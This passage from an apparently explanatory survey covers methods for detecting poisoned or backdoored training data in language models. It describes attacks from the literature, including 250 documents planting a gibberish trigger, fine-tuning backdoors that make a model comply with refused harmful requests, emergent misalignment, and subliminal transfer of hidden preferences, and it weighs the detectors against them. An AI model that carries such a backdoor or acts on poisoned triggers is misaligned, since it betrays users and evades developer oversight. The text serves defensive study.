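Overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed after this removal, but overall accuracy can stay about the same while accuracy for a small group falls. If the filter removes a hospital's only eight instructions in a dialect, testing the model on ten thousand other instructions won't reveal whether it got worse at that dialect. Khaddaj and colleagues cite evidence that many features that help a model handle new inputs occur in only a few training examples. It is safer to use the scores to choose examples for a person to read than to delete examples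 automatically. It is also safer to measure accuracy separately for the groups that the filter flags most often.

### Remote from the data or from a different source?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. An out-of-distribution detector is supposed to recognise inputs that come from a different source than the training data, but distance-based detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples. Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the distance can remove this mismatch.

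A one-dimensional example from their paper shows the difference. Ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and foreign inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. An input at −3 is farther from the ordinary mean than an input at 2, so a detector based on distance ranks it as more suspicious. But the foreign source is about 7.4 times as likely as the ordinary one to produce a value near 2, and only 0.0003 times as likely to produce one near −3. To rank the two inputs correctly, the detector would need some information about the foreign source.

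In practice they found two kinds of failure. First, a classifier may not represent the relevant difference at all. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had learned nothing that separates dogs from cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

In the second failure, the network does represent the difference, but only in a few directions, and variation in the others obscures it. When Li and colleagues chose the number of directions using examples of both familiar and foreign images, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one foreign collection made detection worse for others, so the choice can't be made in advance. Both problems shrank only slowly as models got larger.

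This objection is compatible with Müller and Hein's result, because rescaling embeddings can improve average detection across a set of benchmarks even if the detector still measures distance. Such detectors can still be useful, since foreign inputs are often far from the training data.

The first failure matters less for poisoned training data than for new inputs. The model has already trained on the poisoned examples, and if what they have in common predicts a label, representing it helps the model fit the training data. The second failure remains, because even if a few directions in the latent space separate the poison clearly, a defender with no known poisoned examples must guess which ones. The spectral test is based on the guess that they are the directions with the greatest variance.

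## Checking the training data of language models

Most tests of backdoor detectors poison at least 1% of the training examples. An attack on a large language model may need to poison far less than that. Developers collect much of the training text from the public web, where anyone can add to it.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training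 text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In those experiments, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused.

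Poisoned data can easily make a model produce gibberish, but Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. When Souly and colleagues continued training some poisoned models on clean text, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened.

### Why most alarms would be false

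Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector that flags 99% of poisoned documents and only 0.1% of clean ones. The detector would flag about 248 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones, so only about one in 400 flagged documents would be poisoned.

If π is the share of documents that are poisoned, r the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of clean documents that it flags by mistake, the share of alarms that are real is

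πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Here π is 0.0000025, so f, though small, is still about 400 times πr. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 2.5 in a million. With the current detector, spending one minute on each flagged document would take about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year.

The developer could instead delete every flagged document unread. Two or three poisoned documents would remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments, and 0.1% of the clean text would be lost. Even a detector that caught only 60% would leave 100. False alarms would therefore matter much less, provided that they aren't mostly documents in a rare dialect or on a rare subject. But an attacker who could add 25,000 documents would still have 250 left after a filter that caught 99%.

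This calculation assumes a detector far better than the ones tested so far. The spectral test detects poison by the variance it adds to the activations. At such a low poisoning rate, the poison would have to shift the activations by more than 800 standard deviations to add as much variance as a shift of 6 standard deviations does when 5% of the data is poisoned.

### Anomaly detectors for text

In a fine-tuning collection, a few dozen poisoned examples can be a much larger share of the data, which should make them easier to find. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three text anomaly detectors on 100 poisoned and 5,040 harmless instruction-response pairs. One pair in 51 was poisoned, compared with one example in 400,000 in the calculation above.

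The three detectors were CVDD, which learns a description of normal text; DATE, which learns from prediction tasks that need no labels; and SIK, which converts text embeddings into sparse features. Furukawa and Oprea applied each detector to the instructions, the responses, and both together. In each of these nine settings, they flagged the 2% of texts with the highest scores. They also used a language model to judge every example for quality and safety.

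| Method | Share of poisoned examples found | Share of flagged examples that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| CVDD, responses | 38.8% | 36.9% |
| CVDD, instructions and responses | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| DATE, instructions | 40.0% | 2.0% |
| SIK, responses | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| The five other detector settings | 0% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | 4.1% | 1.7% |

Flagging 2% of the examples at random would give about 2% in both columns, so SIK did no better than chance even in its best setting. The 40% for DATE is less impressive than it looks, because Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before scoring, and the figures are consistent with DATE finding two of only five distinct poisoned instructions.

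CVDD on the responses did nearly 20 times better than chance but still missed most of the poisoned examples. A defender also could not have known in advance to use this setting or to flag 2%. The poisoned examples were on topic and contained nothing openly harmful, so their wording contained little that a detector or a judge could detect.

### Persona vectors

An anomaly detector searches for any kind of difference, whereas in 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for training examples that would push a model toward a trait they had named in advance, such as evil or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They represented each trait by a direction in the model's activations, which they called a persona vector.

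Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find one:

1. Write instructions that ask a model to show the trait, and opposite instructions that ask it not to.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both, for instance what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet.
3. Have a second model score each answer for the trait and for coherence, and discard those that fail on either.
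4. Average one layer's activations over the words of the remaining answers, separately for the two groups, and subtract one average from the other.

The result is

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻,

where h̄⁺ is the average activation with the trait and h̄⁻ the average without it. If adding a multiple of v to the activations makes the model's answers more evil, the direction does affect the trait and doesn't merely accompany it.

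To screen a training example with prompt x and response y, a developer has the model write its own answer y′ to the same prompt. The score, called the projection difference, is

vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where a is the average activation over the response. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the training response has an activation of (3, 2), and the model's own answer has (1, 1). The difference is (2, 1), and the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Training on this example should push the model toward the trait.

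The comparison with the model's own answer matters because training changes a model only where the data differ from what it would have written. If a prompt asks for a villain's speech, the training response and the model's own answer may both lie far along the "evil" direction. The score is then close to zero, and the example will probably have little effect.

Chen's team found that a dataset's average projection difference predicted how strongly a model would show the trait after training on it. In a collection of real conversations, projection difference also identified examples that a language-model judge had not flagged. Some were requests for romantic or sexual role-play, which scored high for sycophancy. Others were answers to vague questions, which encouraged the model to make things up. A judge that reads one example at a time can miss these because a single friendly or confident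 answer doesn't look wrong.

Persona vectors seem stable enough for this use. Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits through the training of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining (the initial training on general text). These early directions could still steer the finished model, although their cosine similarity to the final directions was only about 0.3. Different ways of eliciting a trait produced directions that emphasised different aspects of it, so the score for "evil" depends partly on what the writer of the instructions meant by the word.

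### A signed shift is not a distance

The projection difference measures movement in one direction only. With v = (0.6, 0.8) as before, three training responses might differ from the model's own answers as follows:

| Difference in activation | Euclidean distance | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2 |
| (−2, −1) | 2.24 | −2 |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 0 |

Unlike a distance, the projection difference can be negative, and it can be zero for responses that differ. Taking its absolute value would remove the sign, but would also flag a response much kinder than the model's own as strongly as one much crueller. The third response differs most from the model's own answer but scores zero. That is correct if the score is meant to measure only evil, but the response could still teach the model something else harmful.

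The projection is less general than Euclidean distance but more sensitive. Suppose ordinary responses vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 independent directions. Their typical distance from the mean is √4096 = 64. A shift of 5 in one direction raises it to √(4096 + 25) = 64.2, an increase smaller than the ordinary variation in distance of about 0.7. Measured along the right direction, the same shift is five standard deviations. Li and colleagues described the same difficulty for out-of-distribution detectors, where the direction has to be guessed. A persona vector supplies the direction, but only after someone has named the trait.

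### Concept Influence

The projection difference is a shortcut. Influence functions address the underlying question more directly, by estimating how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. The behaviour is usually the probability of one particular test answer, so the method tends to find training examples that share that answer's wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the test answer with the activation along a chosen direction v, such as a persona vector. Up to a constant factor, the influence of training example z is

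I(z) = −∇f_vᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is how fast the training loss on z changes with each parameter, and f_v is the activation along v on a test input. H is a matrix of second derivatives that accounts for the rest of the training data. The product −H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the parameters would move if z had more weight in training, and ∇f_v converts that movement into a change along v. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter. If giving z more weight would raise the parameter by 0.01, and f_v rises by 5 for each unit of the parameter, the influence is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05.

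Kowal and colleagues show that replacing H and another large matrix with the identity matrix gives approximately the projection difference. This helps explain why the shortcut works, but these simplifications are so drastic that only experiments can show how accurate the shortcut is.

They built four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half containing bad medical advice, insecure code, faulty mathematics or objectionable opinions. Training on such narrow data can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the model and had another model rate how evil its answers were. Removing the examples lowered the rating substantially in every setting. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets for the main model, and the shortcuts did about as well as ordinary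 influence functions in many settings.

The methods differ greatly in cost:

| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Projection of the training response alone | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

At these speeds, 100 million examples would take 66 days with the fastest method and 3.7 years with Concept Influence, though a developer could divide the work among many computers. The projection difference also requires a prompt and a response, which a web page doesn't have, so it suits fine-tuning data better than pretraining text.

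Half of each dataset was harmful, so these results are weak evidence about finding 250 documents among millions. The harmful halves also contained bad advice or faulty work that a careful reader could recognise, so they were well suited to detection with a direction that represents bad behaviour.

### Comparing datasets feature by feature

A developer who doesn't know which trait to look for can compare a new dataset with a trusted one. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this with an embedding whose coordinates have names. Each coordinate corresponds to a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoder has 65,536 features and was trained on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. For each feature, a language model read passages that activate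 it and passages that don't, then gave it a name, so one coordinate might be named "mentions of dogs".

A document's embedding records the highest value of each feature anywhere in the text. To compare two datasets, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of documents in which each feature appears and list the features with the largest differences. If "asks a clarifying question" appears in 30% of one dataset and 10% of the other, the difference is 20 percentage points.

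They tested this on film descriptions of different genres and on answers written in different tones. Another model compared the top five features with the known difference, scoring 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related feature and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone. In a separate comparison of answers from different chatbots, using language models to propose the differences cost two to eight times as much as this method and found smaller differences.

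Frequencies alone can't reveal a rare backdoor, since 250 documents among 100 million change any feature's frequency by at most 0.00025 percentage points. Pairs of features are more promising. Jiang and colleagues look for pairs that appear together unusually often even though their names are unrelated, using the score

ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −ln p(i, j),

where p(i) is the share of documents with feature i and p(i, j) the share with both. The score is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they appear only together. Suppose 4 of 1,000 documents are in Croatian, 20 contain many emojis, and all 4 Croatian ones are among those 20. By chance, 0.08 documents would have both features. The ratio is 50, and the score is ln 50 / −ln 0.004 = 0.71. A rare combination can therefore stand out.

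In one test, 10 artificial texts were added to 990 ordinary ones. Some of the added texts were in Croatian and full of emojis, and others discussed baseball in slang. The method found these combinations. A language model that read the same collection in ten shuffled orders found them in only some of those orders.

They also found a trigger that nobody seems to have planted. In the data used to train Tulu-3, an open language model, responses to mathematics problems in a particular format contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The trained model had learned to add the phrase when given that format. Khaddaj and colleagues argued that natural patterns like this can't be distinguished from backdoors using the data alone. But a developer can read the names of the two features and decide whether they want the model to connect them.

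Two limits matter for safety. A dictionary of this size has over two billion pairs of features, so in a large collection many rare pairs will score high by chance. About 4,000 of the features also had no available name, perhaps because Goodfire, the company that trained the autoencoder, had removed many of the harmful ones. A developer searching for harmful data would most want those harmful features.

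### Checking the trained model instead

A developer can also train on the suspect data and examine the result. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, compares a fine-tuned model with the trusted model it came from. Both process the same 10 to 30 prompts, and the method subtracts one model's activation from the other's at one layer. A sparse autoencoder then splits the difference into features. CANARY discards those that seem to reflect style and adds up the squares of what remains:

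S(x) = ‖Δĥ(x)‖²,

where Δĥ(x) is the filtered difference for prompt x. This is a squared distance between two models' activations for one input, while earlier methods compared one model's activations for two inputs. A high average score leads to an alarm.

Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into harmless fine-tuning data. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the AUROC was 1.000 even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. Fine-tuning on a harmless change of persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, the same as guessing.

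The results were weaker in other tests. With 5% harmful data, the AUROC was about 0.82 for one of the four models tested. It was between 0.82 and 0.86 for the smallest model when Parekh used low-rank fine-tuning, a common, low-compute method that restricts how the parameters can change. In the abstract, Parekh claims a perfect score with 1% harmful data for all four models, but the paper gives results at 1% only for the smallest.

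The paper's formula also conflicts with its main result. In the formula, the score rises by 0.25 for each percentage point of harmful data, with a standard deviation of 0.59. At 1% harmful data, this gives an AUROC of Φ(0.25/(0.59 × √2)) = 0.62, not the reported 1.000. In the reported results, the gap between clean and contaminated models is almost the same at 1% as at 20%. A score that measured the amount of harmful training should grow with it, so something else may separate the two groups. These are one researcher's figures for small models, and until someone replicates them, they are weak evidence that the method works.

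*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) provides broader evidence from 216 poisoned models in two families. Each model had been fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones, which made it insert certain content whenever it performed a particular task. For each of 141 candidate tasks, the researchers measured how far the fine-tuned model's next-word probabilities had moved from the original model's. They then searched the three tasks with the largest changes for content that the fine-tuned model kept repeating and the original model never produced.

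They report that the method detects successful attacks and raises few false alarms on clean models. It needs the second step because harmless fine-tuning also changes the probabilities, so distance from the original model is not enough to identify poison. Distances between hidden activations were no better at locating the poisoned task than distances between output probabilities. In one of Parekh's tests, on recognising harmful prompts, CANARY likewise only matched a comparison of output probabilities (0.96 for both).

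Checking models also makes base rates less of a problem, because it requires one decision per model instead of one per document. Suppose 10 of 1,000 fine-tuned models are poisoned, and a check catches all 10 but wrongly flags 2.5% of the clean ones. It raises about 25 false alarms, so more than a quarter of its alarms are real. Its false-alarm rate is 25 times the document detector's, yet only one in 404 of the document detector's alarms was real.

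### Data with no visible link to the trait

In the cases so far, someone who knew what to look for could usually have found something in the data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a harder case, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

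The effect largely depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) notes that the transfer fell almost to zero when researchers trained a Qwen model on data from an OpenAI model.

A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows why a shared starting point matters. The model's answer to a number task is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. Both parameters start at 1, so the answer is 2. The teacher's b then rises to 2, which makes its answer 3. Training a student from the same starting point to answer 3 raises both parameters equally, to 1.5. The student's preference for owls therefore rises from 1 to 1.5, though its training data contained only numbers. In an unrelated model, the answer might be a + c while the preference for owls is still b, so training on the same numbers would leave b unchanged.

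Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the teacher and student start with identical parameters and the teacher takes one small training step, then a small step of training on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. The proof suggests an explanation for the owl experiment but doesn't strictly apply to it, because that experiment used an instructed teacher and much longer training.

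*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that process images as well as text. It reports that a teacher's preferences pass to the student through an unrelated task with pictures and numbers, and that the effect grows with the amount of teacher-generated data. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that the original effect doesn't appear reliably for every preference and model. The researchers made the transfer far more reliable by adding a vector to the teacher's activations to bias it. After training, the student's activations had shifted along the same vector in the same layers. A check of the trained student's activations could therefore reveal the preference, but only if it examined the right direction.

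### Can the data give any warning?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict such effects before training. Each of their four datasets would give a model a preference for one target (pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City). Filtering had removed visible references to the targets, and neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o detected anything. Before training the model on a dataset, the researchers averaged its activations over the data. They added a multiple of that average to its activations while it answered questions about its favourites, and recorded how often it named the target.

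| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are good. The third has the right direction but greatly understates the change, and the fourth is wrong. Training on ordinary data also lowered the figure for New York City, to 0.8%, so something about fine-tuning in general caused that fall, which the method missed. Wang and colleagues tried a range of multipliers and reported the best result, but a defender would need a rule for choosing one in advance. Every example in these datasets came from the biased source, and a mixture with ordinary data would be a harder test. Still, the results suggest that a model's activations can contain some trace of a preference that readers don't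 see in the text.

An embedding that tracks perceived change can't be expected to contain that trace. People see no more difference between a list of numbers from the owl-loving teacher and one from an ordinary teacher than between two lists from the same teacher, so an embedding with d = k × h would place them no farther apart. Making the embedding agree better with people would make this failure more certain.

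Subliminal learning therefore shows that harmful examples do not always differ from harmless ones in meaning. False labels show this too, but a reader can see that they are wrong, whereas a list of numbers from the owl-loving teacher contains no error. The same list can pass on a preference to one model and have no effect on another, so whether it is harmful depends on the model that trains on it as well as on the text. Methods such as influence functions at least measure what matters here, which is an example's effect on that particular model, though Kowal and colleagues tested theirs on data with visible faults.

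The shared-base-model condition suggests recording which model generated each dataset and not training that model's close relatives on the output. This precaution isn't enough on its own, because Draganov and colleagues report poisoning that survived eleven data-level defences and passed between unrelated models. Developers also have to test the trained model for unwanted traits, but they will find a hidden preference only if they think to ask about the right subject.
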